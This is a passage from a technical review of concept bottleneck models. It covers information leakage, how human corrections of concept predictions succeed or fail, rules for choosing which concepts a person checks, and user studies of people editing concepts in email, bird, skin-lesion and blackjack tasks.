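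A factor can also be on the list but have almost no effect on the decision. The robots' knees are relevant to their type, but the encoder detected them no better than chance. The researchers barred the decision stage from giving knees a negative weight, a restriction they thought a designer might plausibly choose. The true weight was negative, so the restricted weight became zero. This made the model more accurate before corrections, because its decisions no longer depended on an unreliable factor. But knees needed correction most often, and correcting them no longer affected the decision. Correcting every factor therefore added only 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy, compared with about 8 without the restriction.

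The decision stage may also fail to learn how the factors combine. In another task from the same benchmark, a system determines whether a completed Sudoku board is valid from 27 factors, one for each row, column and block. A single faulty row makes the board invalid, but three of the four kinds of model still gave uncertain predictions for boards with only a few faults. Of the boards that these models had left undecided, 38% to 49% stayed undecided even after a program had verified all 27 factors.

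### The case for keeping some leakage

When the list of factors is incomplete, leaked information can make up for the missing factors. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and designers can't foresee every factor that will matter. On this view, removing all leakage makes systems too inaccurate to be useful.

The paper therefore proposes a category of *benign leakage*, in which the leaked information makes up for what the factors lack and is separate from the part of the representation that a correction overwrites. In the sparrow example, one number could record whether the chest is striped and another how faint the stripes are. Setting the first number to 1 would leave the second intact, and the system would still name species A.

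To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that penalises wrong decisions made with fully corrected factors:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | c)), y)

Here g(x | c) is the encoder's output with every named factor set to its true value and everything else left unchanged. Marcou and colleagues' special training, described earlier, follows the same idea.

The main test used 22 of the 112 bird factors and 500 unnamed values computed from the image. Without corrections, the model was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the unnamed values. It was also more accurate on average over the series of corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models trained without the extra term almost stop responding to corrections when the list of factors is incomplete.

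To see whether the model still used the named factors, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five values with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two versions of the model without unnamed values that differed only in their random starting point. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.0. This suggests that the named factors kept their roles, but the comparison doesn't measure the combined effect of the 500 unnamed values, whose small weights could add up.

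The two papers disagree less about correction than their titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, a separate value for useful information that the factors don't cover, so that this information stays out of the named values. Both positions imply that the number a person overwrites should contain only the factor, but they disagree about the rest of the system. If all leakage is gone, a person who has checked every factor has checked everything the decision depends on, but the decision can only be as good as the list of factors. Benign leakage makes the decision more accurate, but she can no longer check everything it depends on. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its decisions either, and is less accurate.

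The case for benign leakage is weaker on the requirement that the leaked information be separate, because the extra training term directly encourages only the other condition. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes, with some experimental support, that separation will follow because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. Designers who choose a leaky model therefore need to test how it responds to corrections.

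### Faulty conventions

Some corrections fail because of how researchers or designers convert an observation into a value. A common convention is to set a factor to 0 when the relevant part of the object isn't visible. Shin and colleagues tested this convention on bird photographs for which the encoder had predicted every factor correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its original level.

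The convention marks a feature as absent when the image does not show whether it is present. If a black tern's wing is hidden, for example, setting "black wing" to 0 counts as evidence against the correct species, because black terns have black wings. Shin and colleagues advise against such edits, and Koh and colleagues had already avoided them in their bird test.

The usual bird labels are set by majority vote, which causes a different problem. Most photographs of black terns in the dataset show black underparts, but some show white ones. The vote labels every black tern as having black underparts, so the system learns to expect them. Shin and colleagues found that it could identify the atypical birds correctly when it wrongly recorded their underparts as black, while the true value could lead to a wrong answer. A person who truthfully corrects the value to "white" may therefore change a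 right decision into a wrong one.

A hypothetical system infers people's occupations from photographs and uses race as a factor. If most physicians in its data were white, majority voting would label every physician as white, and the system would recognise an Asian man as a physician only if it recorded him as white.

The vote also accounts for much of the benefit of corrections in the bird experiments. When Shin and colleagues trained and tested on the original labels, correcting factors in random order did not reduce the error, and neither did starting with the factors that the encoder predicted with the least confidence. Starting with the factors whose predictions were furthest from the true values, which requires knowing those values in advance, helped somewhat, but the error began to rise after about ten corrections. However, some of these corrections were probably wrong because the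 original labels are noisy.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Corrections would be especially useful when an input is unusual, such as a noisy x-ray that an expert can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that many models respond poorly to corrections in these cases.

The problem affects models that let extra information through on purpose. Many represent each factor by a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of a single number. The encoder computes one embedding for "yes" and one for "no" from the image, and a correction selects between them. If the image is noisy, both embeddings may be unlike anything the decision stage received during training, and selecting the right one doesn't fix that mismatch. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the effect *leakage poisoning*.

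In one experiment, researchers added random speckles to test photographs and had a program correct the factors. Even with every factor corrected, a model with embeddings was much less accurate on speckled photographs than on clean ones. An ordinary bottleneck model was equally accurate on both. Each correction in that model replaces a value with a constant, so once every factor is corrected, nothing from the noisy image can reach the decision.

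One proposed minimum standard for corrections is that, after a person corrects some factors, the system should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that receives only those factors and no image. A system that falls below this level would be more accurate if it ignored the image.

Their own model, MixCEM, tries to meet the standard by building each embedding from two parts:

embedding = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × part computed from the image

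The fixed part is the same for every image. H(p) is the entropy of the encoder's predicted probability p for the factor. It is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The model keeps about 92% of the image-based part at p = 0.99, about 53% at p = 0.9, and none of it at p = 0.5. Encoders tend to be less certain about unusual inputs, so the image has less influence when its information is less reliable.

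Before any corrections, speckles on 5% of the pixels reduced MixCEM's accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7% on bird photographs with a quarter of the usual factors. An older embedding model's accuracy fell to 24.1%. Corrections helped MixCEM considerably more than the older model, with an advantage of up to about 48% on speckled animal photographs. MixCEM met the minimum standard in most tests but fell short on a set of everyday photographs and briefly on faces. When the list of factors was incomplete, corrections did not always restore the accuracy MixCEM had on clean images.

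These tests probably overstate what a person could achieve, because the program copied in the factor labels of the original photographs, whereas a person would have only the speckled version. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if the expert can't recognise the factor either. The later paper in defence of leakage accepts that such shifts can severely weaken corrections.

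### Checks before deployment

High accuracy doesn't rule out these failures. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) studied models whose factor labels came from vision-language models. Many of the models they studied reached correct decisions from poor factors, and even accurate factors often scored poorly on other measures of quality, such as leakage.

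The rounding test from *Measuring What Matters* is the easiest check because it requires no factor labels. Designers round the encoder's factor values to yes or no and see whether decisions get worse. If they do, the cause may be leakage, or only that the decision stage was trained on values with a different scale, as can happen with sequential training. In either case, a person who confirms a correct factor could make the decision worse.

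Designers can measure leakage more directly if they have true factor labels for a sample of cases. Debole and colleagues rank the factors by how closely their true values relate to the right decision. They then train one simple classifier on the true values of the least related factors, and another on the encoder's values for the same factors. If the second classifier predicts the decision better, the encoder's values contain information about the decision that the true values don't. They repeat this while adding factors one at a time, and average the gaps between the two classifiers into a score that is 0 when the encoder's values are never more informative than the true ones.

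Designers can also use these labels to simulate corrections. If they correct every factor at once, the error that remains is what a person could never repair, either because factors are missing or because the decision stage misuses them. This test cannot detect a reasoning shortcut, because a sound rule gives the right answer once all its inputs are right. Correcting one factor at a time can expose the shortcut. In the example with even and odd digits, correcting any one digit alone makes a right sum wrong.

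Changing the rule is another way to find a shortcut. Bembenek and Murray point out that a symbol-correct system for adding digits can subtract them without further training if someone replaces the addition rule with a subtraction rule. A system that reads a 3 and a 5 as 4 and 4 returns the right sum but gives 0 for the difference instead of −2.

In these tests, the labels should describe the individual case and mark anything not visible as unknown. Designers can then report separate results for atypical cases, such as the terns with white underparts, which an average over all birds would hide. They can also repeat the simulated corrections on blurred or noisy inputs. If accuracy with every factor corrected is lower than on clean inputs, the damaged image is still affecting the decision through a route that a person cannot correct.

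## Choosing which factors a person should check

The bird models described above output 112 factors for each photograph. From answer times recorded with the dataset, Shin and colleagues estimate that a person needs about 0.7 seconds per factor, so checking all of them would take about 80 seconds. Most of the factors would already be correct. If a person has time to check only a few, the benefit of correction depends on which ones she chooses.

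### Orders fixed in advance

*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) distinguishes static policies, which use the same order of factors for every input, from dynamic policies, which choose an order for each input.

Koh and colleagues used a static policy for the knee x-rays. On a separate set of x-rays with known signs, they corrected one sign at a time, measured how much the grades improved, and ranked the signs by that improvement. A radiologist can learn this order once, but she then checks the signs in the same order for every x-ray, regardless of which ones the encoder got wrong.

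Ranking factors one at a time also ignores overlap between them. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the order step by step. Each step adds the factor cᵢ with the highest value of

I(cᵢ; y) − average of I(cᵢ; cⱼ) over the factors cⱼ already chosen

The first term measures how much the factor reveals about the decision, and the second measures how much it repeats what earlier factors have revealed. In their example, once "red breast" is on the list, "red chest" adds little, so "beak shape" comes next. They also train separate simple classifiers on the first 8 factors, the first 16, and so on. A person with time for 8 checks can therefore use the smallest classifier and check every factor its decision depends on.

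Chen and colleagues argue that this order keeps the number of checks small even when a model has many factors. In their example, a person checks the list level by level and stops once the decision is right. Suppose each level contains r times as many factors as the one before, and the probability of having to check it is γ times the probability for the previous level. If γ equals 1/r, the expected number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

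Their data don't clearly support the logarithmic result. They estimated γ at 0.96 on birds, but levels that double in size, such as 8, 16 and 32, would require a γ of 0.5. At 0.96, their formula implies that the person's work grows almost in proportion to the number of factors. The logarithmic result would require each level to be only about 4% larger than the last. The argument also assumes that the person can tell when the decision has become right, and someone who can may not need the factors.

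Designers can also make a few checks more effective by choosing better factors when they build the system. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on systems that learn to act by trial and error. The researchers deliberately undertrained the systems and then corrected a random subset of factors. With factors chosen for their relevance to the decision, the systems earned 40% more reward than with any alternative set in a pole-balancing task and 87% more in a grid-world task. In two video games, the advantage was only 4% and 0.5%. One variant of the method, which chose factors partly by the encoder's accuracy, could do worse after corrections because they removed the inaccuracy that its choice of factors had accounted for.

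### Rules that adapt to each case

Dynamic policies score every factor for the current case and have the person check the highest-scoring one. Shin and colleagues compared several such policies, using random selection as the baseline.

The simplest picks the factor the encoder is least sure of:

score = H(ĉᵢ)

H is again the entropy, so a factor with a predicted probability of 0.5 scores highest. This rule ignores the decision stage, so it can pick a factor that hardly affects the final decision.

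A second rule picks the factor that contributes most to the decision:

score = Σⱼ |ĉᵢ × ∂fⱼ/∂ĉᵢ|

The derivative measures how quickly the decision stage's output for option j changes with the factor. In a linear decision stage, it equals the factor's weight.

The other two rules try out both possible answers before asking. Let ŷ be the current probabilities of the possible decisions, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ the probabilities after setting the factor to 0 or 1. The expected change in the decision is

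score = (1 − ĉᵢ) × D(ŷ₀, ŷ) + ĉᵢ × D(ŷ₁, ŷ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The expected drop in the decision's uncertainty is

score = H(ŷ) − [(1 − ĉᵢ) × H(ŷ₀) + ĉᵢ × H(ŷ₁)]

Shin and colleagues print this last formula with the opposite sign, but their description of the rule matches the version given here.

The rules can disagree even with two factors. Suppose an email filter gives "time pressure" (A) much more weight than "reply request" (B):

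score = 4A + B − 2.5

For one email, the encoder outputs A = 0.7 and B = 0.5. The score is 0.8 and the probability of fraud is 0.69, so the filter flags the email.

| Factor | Predicted value | Uncertainty (bits) | Fraud probability if set to 0 | Fraud probability if set to 1 | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, time pressure | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| B, reply request | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.03 |

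The expected change for A is 0.3 × 0.71 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.28, where 0.71 and 0.10 are the divergences for the two answers. Under the uncertainty rule, the recipient checks B, but the filter will flag the email whatever she answers. Under the expected-change rule, she checks A, and a "no" would clear the email.

Trying both answers for all 112 bird factors takes 226 runs of the decision stage, or about 7 milliseconds at the speed Shin and colleagues measured. The choice of rule for selecting factors therefore has almost no effect on computing time.

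### Simulated comparisons

On bird photographs, Shin and colleagues' program had to correct 43 randomly chosen factors per photograph to halve the error, but only 12 when it corrected the most uncertain factors first. After 20 corrections, the error had fallen by less than 4 percentage points with random selection and by more than 16 when the most uncertain factors came first. Both reductions depend on the species-wide labels, as described above.

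The advantage also shrinks when the program corrects related factors together, for example all the wing colours. Halving the error then required correcting 11 of the 28 groups with random selection and 7 with the uncertainty rule. The contribution rule no longer beat random selection. Shin and colleagues suspect that averaging the scores within a group hides the important factors.

No rule was best everywhere, so a designer would have to compare the rules on the system she intends to use. On the skin photographs, the expected-change rule did best of the practical rules, but its lead over random selection was smaller than the best rule's lead on birds. Results varied most for the rule based on the expected drop in uncertainty. It did worse than random selection on artificial data in which no two classes were alike, but best of the practical rules when classes came in groups of ten similar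 ones. It also did worse than random selection on birds if the decision stage was trained on predicted factors instead of true ones.

Someone responsible for many cases can check more factors in some than in others. Shin and colleagues compared a fixed number of corrections per photograph with a fixed total for a batch, which the program could divide among the photographs in any way. The shared total worked at least as well under every rule for choosing factors, and usually better, because it allowed extra corrections on the hard photographs.

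All these comparisons treat every correction as if it took the same time. Shin and colleagues found from recorded answer times that the expected-change rule tends to pick slower questions first, but this didn't change its lead over random selection on the bird data.

### Selection with small decision trees

Scores for single factors can miss factors that matter only in combination. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a set of small decision trees to imitate the decision stage. Each photograph follows one path through each tree. A path tests at most three factors and adds an amount to each species' score. The method ranks the paths by how much these amounts differ between species, and the person checks the factors on the top path first.

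Shen and colleagues tested this on bird images, including a version where each species' typical background changed between training and testing. With an ordinary linear decision stage, choosing factors by the trees' ranking raised accuracy much more than choosing them by a ranking based on the linear weights.

They also tried the trees as the decision stage. On the photographs with changed backgrounds, the trees needed seven correction steps to reach the accuracy that the linear stage reached after 30. Part of this advantage may arise because corrections can be entered into the trees as a plain yes or no, while the linear stage needs the percentile conversion. Before any correction, the trees were about four percentage points less accurate than the linear stage.

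A further test used news articles and restaurant reviews. Three doctoral students labelled the factors in a small set of texts that the system had got wrong. One reviewer praised everything except the loud music and gave four stars, but the system predicted five because of a factor called "customer expectations", which the review never mentioned. The trees' ranking put that factor in its first set, so the rating was fixed in one step. Correcting factors in the order given by the trees fixed wrong predictions in fewer steps than the alternatives and left fewer unfixed, while the ranking from linear weights did worse than random selection. Because the students labelled only texts with wrong predictions, the test doesn't measure how often the same checks would make a correct prediction wrong.

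### Fixed budgets

In practice nobody knows in advance which decisions are wrong, so a selection method also has to choose the cases. The protocol in *Measuring What Matters* does both. For a set of factors S, it calculates the probability that a person's answers would reverse the decision:

resp(S) = sum of p(a) over all answers a that reverse the decision

Here p(a) is the encoder's probability for those answers. In the email example, "time pressure" has a value of 0.3, because only a "no" reverses the decision and the encoder assigns "no" a 30% probability. "Reply request" has a value of 0. The protocol picks the set of at most b factors with the highest value, where b is the number of checks allowed, and skips the case if that value is 0.2 or less.

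The researchers applied this to the robot task, using a bottleneck model with the seven factors that best describe the true rule. They compared three sources of corrections: the true values, a simulated person who is right about each factor 80% of the time, and a language model given the picture.

| Factors corrected per selected robot | True values | Simulated person, 80% right | Language model |
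|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

When corrections used the true values, one well-chosen check brought nearly all the benefit. When a simulated person made the corrections, further checks reduced the benefit, probably because the encoder had mostly got those factors right and the person sometimes got them wrong. It can therefore be better to limit the number of checks even if checking takes no time or money.

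The language model was also right about roughly 80% of the factors overall, but its answers about knees, the factor that needed correction most often, were no better than guesses. When the researchers swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, their results also swapped. A good selection rule picks factors that the encoder predicts poorly, and people's average accuracy doesn't show how accurate they are on those factors. A later section describes some systems that learn when to hand a factor to a fallible person.

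For the Sudoku task, the protocol selects boards on which the system is too unsure to decide and has a person verify one factor at a time. It chooses the factor with the highest value of

q(1 − q) × (change in the decision's probability between "no" and "yes") / (cost of checking)

where q is the encoder's probability for the factor. After each answer the system recomputes the decision, and it stops asking once it is sure enough. The researchers then measured the work saved, which is the share of boards decided minus the average share of factors that a person had to verify.

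Without any checks, the ordinary bottleneck model decided 79.8% of the boards at a target accuracy of 99%. With up to three checks per undecided board, it decided 84.0%, and the work saved was 81.9%. With no limit, it decided 88.5%, but the work saved fell to 74.5% because people made many checks on boards that stayed undecided. The 74.5% figure varied widely between runs. In one of the four kinds of model, the work saved kept rising all the way to unlimited checks.

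### Confident mistakes

Most of these rules rely on the encoder's own probabilities, so they rarely lead a person to an error the encoder is confident about. Suppose the encoder in the email example gives "time pressure" a value of 0.99 and the email contains none. That factor's uncertainty falls from 0.88 bits to 0.08. The expected change falls from 0.28 to about 0.015, because the rule gives only 1% weight to the answer that would clear the email. The benchmark's protocol skips the email.

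The contribution rule is a partial exception because it gives a high score to a confident "yes" on a factor with a large weight. A confident "no" has a value near 0, so it scores near 0. Random checks and fixed orders can find both kinds of confident mistake, but they waste more checks.

In Shin and colleagues' main comparison, the impractical rule mentioned earlier gave the best results. It starts with the predictions furthest from the truth, so it finds errors however confident the encoder is. On artificial data with very noisy inputs, its lead over the practical rules grew, and the uncertainty rule did worse than the other practical rules. Shin and colleagues suspect that when an encoder is very inaccurate, its uncertainty has little to do with its actual errors.

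### A memory of past corrections

Another way to find errors is to look for cases that resemble earlier mistakes. CB2M, the system with a correction memory from *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, stores the encoder's internal representation of cases that the model got wrong. If a new case lies close enough to a set number of these stored mistakes, CB2M flags it for a person to check.

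The researchers compared this with flagging cases where the model is least confident of its final decision. They tested both methods on birds and on deciding whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, where the digit is the factor. In two of the tests, colours in the training images revealed the answer but were missing or misleading in later images. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a randomly chosen mistake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct case, which would be 50% for guessing.

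| Images | Low confidence | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 83.7% | 84.8% |
| Birds, misleading colour patches | 77.4% | 85.1% |
| Digits, one digit rare in training | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Digits, misleading colours | 65.7% | 83.4% |

The memory helped most where the model had learned a misleading cue, which was also where the model's confidence was least informative. In those tests, both methods could use some images without the misleading colours. On ordinary digits, where the few mistakes had little in common, the memory scored only 64.6%, compared with 93.3% for low confidence.

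Flagging cases and choosing factors can be combined. When the researchers used the memory to pick bird photographs and the expected-change rule to pick factors, correcting 10 of the 28 groups gave about 60% of the possible improvement, and correcting more than 19 added almost nothing.

CB2M can also reapply stored corrections to similar cases without further human input. The table shows decision accuracy before and after this reuse, next to the accuracy after retraining the model on the same data.

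| Images | Before | With reused corrections | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted bird photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits, one digit rare in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits, misleading colours | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The bird test made it easy to find relevant corrections in the memory. The memory held corrections for the original photographs, and the test images were blurred or otherwise altered copies of them, so a match usually showed the same bird. In a harder test, a model trained on handwritten digits was applied to photographs of house numbers. Reusing corrections raised its accuracy from 51.0% to 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

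The designers set the memory to act only on close matches. In the three tests in the table, it applied corrections to 1–3% of the cases the model had already got right and missed 64–87% of the model's mistakes.

These figures come from simulated corrections, which were always true. A false one could spread widely, because the memory reused corrections about 7,800 times on the house numbers. Even a true correction can be wrong for a neighbour, for example when the memory copies "white underparts" from an unusual black tern to an ordinary one. The researchers acknowledge that a malicious user could plant false corrections, but they point out that people can inspect the memory and delete a bad entry, whereas a bad correction is much harder to remove once a model has been retrained on it.

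### Feedback that revises the decision stage

Both uses of the memory target errors in the factors. If the factors are right but the decision stage uses them badly, someone has to change that stage. *Right for the Right Concept* studied this problem with computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, divided into three classes. A scene belonged to the first class if it contained a large cube and a large cylinder. In every training scene of that class, the large cube was grey, so the decision stage learned to rely on grey. In the test scenes, the cube could be any colour.

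In this method, a person marks explanations that show how much each factor of each object contributed to the decision. The researchers simulated this marking using the true class rules. After further training, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 91.3% on the test scenes and from 91.0% to 95.0% on a version with seven classes.

Marking scenes one by one is slow, so the researchers also tried a single instruction for all scenes: never use the colour grey. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. If the three classes count equally, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. The results varied considerably between runs, but they suggest that even a correct rule can reduce accuracy on cases it was not meant for. If a person wrongly banned a factor that matters, undoing the ban would require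 retraining the decision stage.

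## Experiments in which people could edit the factors

Programs made most of the corrections described so far by copying in true values. But people may overlook a wrong factor, change a correct one or never touch the factors. Two teams gave people a working two-step system with editable factors and measured how well they decided.

### The two teams' designs

Bogani and colleagues recruited people in the UK through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and analysed the answers of 705 of them. In one experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people identified which of two species of sparrow appeared in each photograph. Everyone judged ten items, eight of which the system classified correctly. Participants got no feedback on their answers.

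Emails are familiar, but their factors are partly a matter of opinion. By contrast, most people can see whether a sparrow's chest is striped or its throat is white, even though few can tell the two sparrows apart. Each system reported six factors, three pointing to each class.

Each experiment had four groups. The first worked without the system. The second saw only its decision, or label. The third also saw the factors, as blue boxes for "yes" and grey boxes for "no". The fourth could click a box to switch the factor and see the recomputed decision. A second click restored the original value. Participants then gave their own answer, which didn't have to match the system's. The accuracy figures therefore describe people's answers, not the recomputed decisions.

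The other team, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), ran two smaller experiments, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In the first, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma, a skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The system reported 22 factors, such as "plaque" and "scale", and diagnosed seven of the ten photographs correctly. All 12 clinicians could edit the factors with sliders from 0 to 1, and half also saw heat maps of the pixels that had influenced each factor.

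In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack. The system read a picture of the cards, reported factors such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, and suggested a move. A move counted as correct if a published strategy guide recommended it. Half the players used a system that suggested the correct move for 98.9% of test hands. The other half used a weaker system, which was right for 81.3% because its training pictures showed aces and sevens in a different design. The paper also gives the systems' accuracies as 99.8% and 96.4%, but those figures measure accuracy on the factors, not the moves.

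Bogani and colleagues criticise both experiments. The blackjack groups had only 13 players each, and blackjack is unlike the classification tasks usually used with concept bottleneck models. The sliders let people set a yes-or-no factor to, say, 0.6, which has no clear meaning. Neither experiment had an unaided group, and the clinicians' experiment had no group that saw only the label or couldn't edit the factors. These criticisms are mostly fair, although each blackjack player did play the first game without the system. Players chose the correct move 74.4% of the time in that game, but they also had the least practice then.

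*Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, 2025), a doctoral thesis that describes the same experiments in more detail, reports that players who could see but not edit the factors saw only three of them, while players who could edit them saw the whole list. Any difference between these groups could therefore come from the number of factors shown. However, the clinicians were the only participants in either team's work who had professional expertise in the task.

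### Accuracy with and without editing

The table shows how often participants gave the right answer in the experiments by Bogani and colleagues.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Visible factors | 83% | 82% |
| Editable factors | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy significantly, with no significant difference between them. On birds, both groups that saw factors did significantly better than the unaided group, but the label-only group didn't. Being able to edit the factors made no measurable difference compared with just seeing them. The groups with factors were only slightly more accurate than the system, which got about 80% of the items right.

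Furby and colleagues found a similar pattern in blackjack. The table shows how often players chose the correct move.

| Support | Stronger system | Weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Visible factors | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable factors, player never edited | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable factors, player edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Editable factors and heat maps, player never edited | 83.4% | 83.5% |
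| Editable factors and heat maps, player edited | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Players who saw the factors did better than players who saw only the label, though the difference was only just significant. Players who edited the factors did better than players who could have edited but didn't when the system was the weaker one, but not when it was the stronger one. Overall, the difference between these two groups was not significant. The paper reports averages of 83.3% for players who edited and 84.7% for the rest, but the two figures are probably swapped, because the reported average of 83.6% for all players fits only if they are.

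The clinicians were right about 78% of the photographs whether or not they edited any factors. This is better than the system's 70%, but the study had no unaided group, so it isn't clear whether the system helped them.

### Which factors people edited

Bogani and colleagues are the only ones of the two teams to report hit rates and false-edit rates.

| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (wrong factors edited) | 22% | 33% |
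| False-edit rate (correct factors edited) | 9% | 5% |
| Participants who never edited | 36% | 35% |

People clearly had some ability to tell wrong factors from correct ones, especially on birds, but they left most of the wrong factors unchanged, in large part because about a third of the participants never edited anything. Assuming those participants saw about as many wrong factors as everyone else, the rest changed about 34% of the wrong email factors and 51% of the wrong bird factors.

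The supplement to the paper shows that a factor counted as edited if the participant clicked on it at least once while judging an item, even if they then switched it back. The instructions told participants to set the factors to match their own view, but also to try out changes to see whether the decision would change. Some "false edits" and some "hits" were therefore probably participants trying out changes, not correcting factors.

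The email rates are also less reliable than the bird rates because the true values are less certain. Language models had produced the factor labels in the email dataset, and Bogani and colleagues renamed some of the factors. For example, participants saw "update notification" for a factor that the dataset calls "curiosity". When two of the researchers independently labelled the factors in the selected items, they agreed on 74% of the email values and 90% of the bird values. A participant who disagreed with an email label may therefore have been right. If many labels were wrong, the true hit rate was probably higher than 22% and the true false-edit rate lower than 9%.

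Even a low false-edit rate can produce many false edits, because most factors are usually correct. If one of the six factors is wrong, a person judging a bird would, at the measured rates, edit an average of 0.33 wrong factors and 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 correct ones. For an email, the averages would be 0.22 and 0.45, so about two out of three edits would change a correct factor. A later section calculates when such a mix of edits does more harm than good.

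The clinicians edited even less. According to Furby, they saw 2,051 factor values in total, and the reported averages imply that they edited about 80. The encoder predicted 91% of factors correctly on its test images. If it was equally accurate on these ten photographs, about 180 of the values the clinicians saw were wrong, so they changed fewer than half of the wrong values even if they never changed a correct one. Five of the 12 clinicians never edited a factor, and neither did 29 of the 52 blackjack players who could.

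### Repair and exploration

Furby and colleagues tried to distinguish edits meant to repair a factor from edits meant to explore how the system worked. They counted an edit as a repair if the person changed the factor only once for that item and moved the slider to within 0.1 of either end, and they counted all other edits as exploration. This is only a guess at people's intentions, since someone can also test a hypothetical by moving the slider once to near one end.

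By this rule, 48 of the clinicians' 93 edits were repairs, all made by the group without heat maps. The group with heat maps made only 11 edits, all exploratory. Furby and colleagues suggest that these clinicians had already learned enough from the maps about how the system worked. With six clinicians in each group, one or two clinicians who made many edits could also have produced the difference.

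In blackjack, 83 of 243 edits were repairs. Players of the stronger system, which had few wrong factors to repair, made 11 repairs in 84 edits, while players of the weaker system made 72 in 159. Most people edited less as they went through the task, but players kept making about two edits per hand when the system had misread a card. Both results suggest that many players could tell when a factor needed repair.

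Two edits per hand may have been the minimum needed. Whether the dealer's card is worth ten is a yes-or-no factor. If each possible total for the player's hand also has its own yes-or-no factor, correcting a total from 15 to 16 takes two edits, turning off "15" and turning on "16". After the first edit, the decision stage would receive a hand with no total, so the move it suggests would mean little.

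### Cases the system got wrong

Factor correction is meant to be a fallback for when the system is wrong. In the experiments by Bogani and colleagues, each participant saw two items that the system misclassified. The paper's text gives only some of the accuracies for these items. The other accuracies in this table, marked "about" or given as a range, are estimates based on the paper's other results.

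| Support | Emails, system wrong | Birds, system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 66% | about 69% |
| Label only | 55% | about 55% |
| Visible factors | 68% | 50–55% |
| Editable factors | about 63% | 60% |

The estimate for unaided bird participants comes from their overall accuracy of 73% and their accuracy of 74% on the eight birds that the system classified correctly. If w is their accuracy on the other two, then

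0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × w = 73

which gives w = 69. Because the published figures are rounded, the true value could be four or five points higher or lower. For emails, the estimates come from the differences between groups in the paper's regression results, which put the unaided group slightly below the group with visible factors.

On misclassified emails, people who saw the factors did significantly better than people who saw only the label, apparently because the factors made them less likely to follow a wrong label. But the unaided group did almost as well as those who saw the factors, so the factors seem mainly to have offset the harm from the label. Being able to edit the factors brought no further benefit, and the estimate for people who could edit them is slightly lower than for those who could only see them.

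On birds that the system misclassified, all three supported groups seem to have done worse than the group without support. On birds that it classified correctly, accuracy rose from 74% without support to 90% with visible factors and 89% with editable ones. Seeing the factors thus made people more willing to accept the system's correct labels, and perhaps its wrong ones too. The overall gain on birds came from the eight items on which the system needed no correction.

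None of the differences on misclassified birds was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the apparent harm is uncertain. The results for misclassified items also come from very few examples, at most six emails and four photographs. The unaided group in the bird experiment may have been unusually attentive, because most of its original members were excluded for failing attention checks. Bogani and colleagues excluded 196 people from the experiment for this reason, including 130 from the unaided group, which left 85 in that group.

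The table also shows why agreement with a wrong label isn't always overreliance. People with the label alone gave the wrong answer to 45% of the misclassified emails, but unaided people also got about 34% of them wrong. Only the difference of about 11 percentage points can reasonably be attributed to the label.

Better editing might have corrected many of the bird decisions. The decision stage identified the species correctly in all 59 test photographs when it received the dataset's factor labels. The species-wide labels make this easy, but the result does show that the decision stage uses its factors. The low accuracy on these birds is therefore more likely to have come from people missing factor errors or being reluctant to rely on the recomputed decision.

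### Whether editing itself helped

Participants answered 88% of bird items correctly when they edited at least one factor and 79% when they edited none. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never edited from the bird results, accuracy in the group with editable factors rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79%.

This second comparison is unfair because it excludes people who didn't edit from one group but keeps them in the others. People who choose to edit may be more careful or more motivated, and so might have done better anyway. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but think self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because removing the same kind of people from the email experiment didn't produce a comparable improvement.

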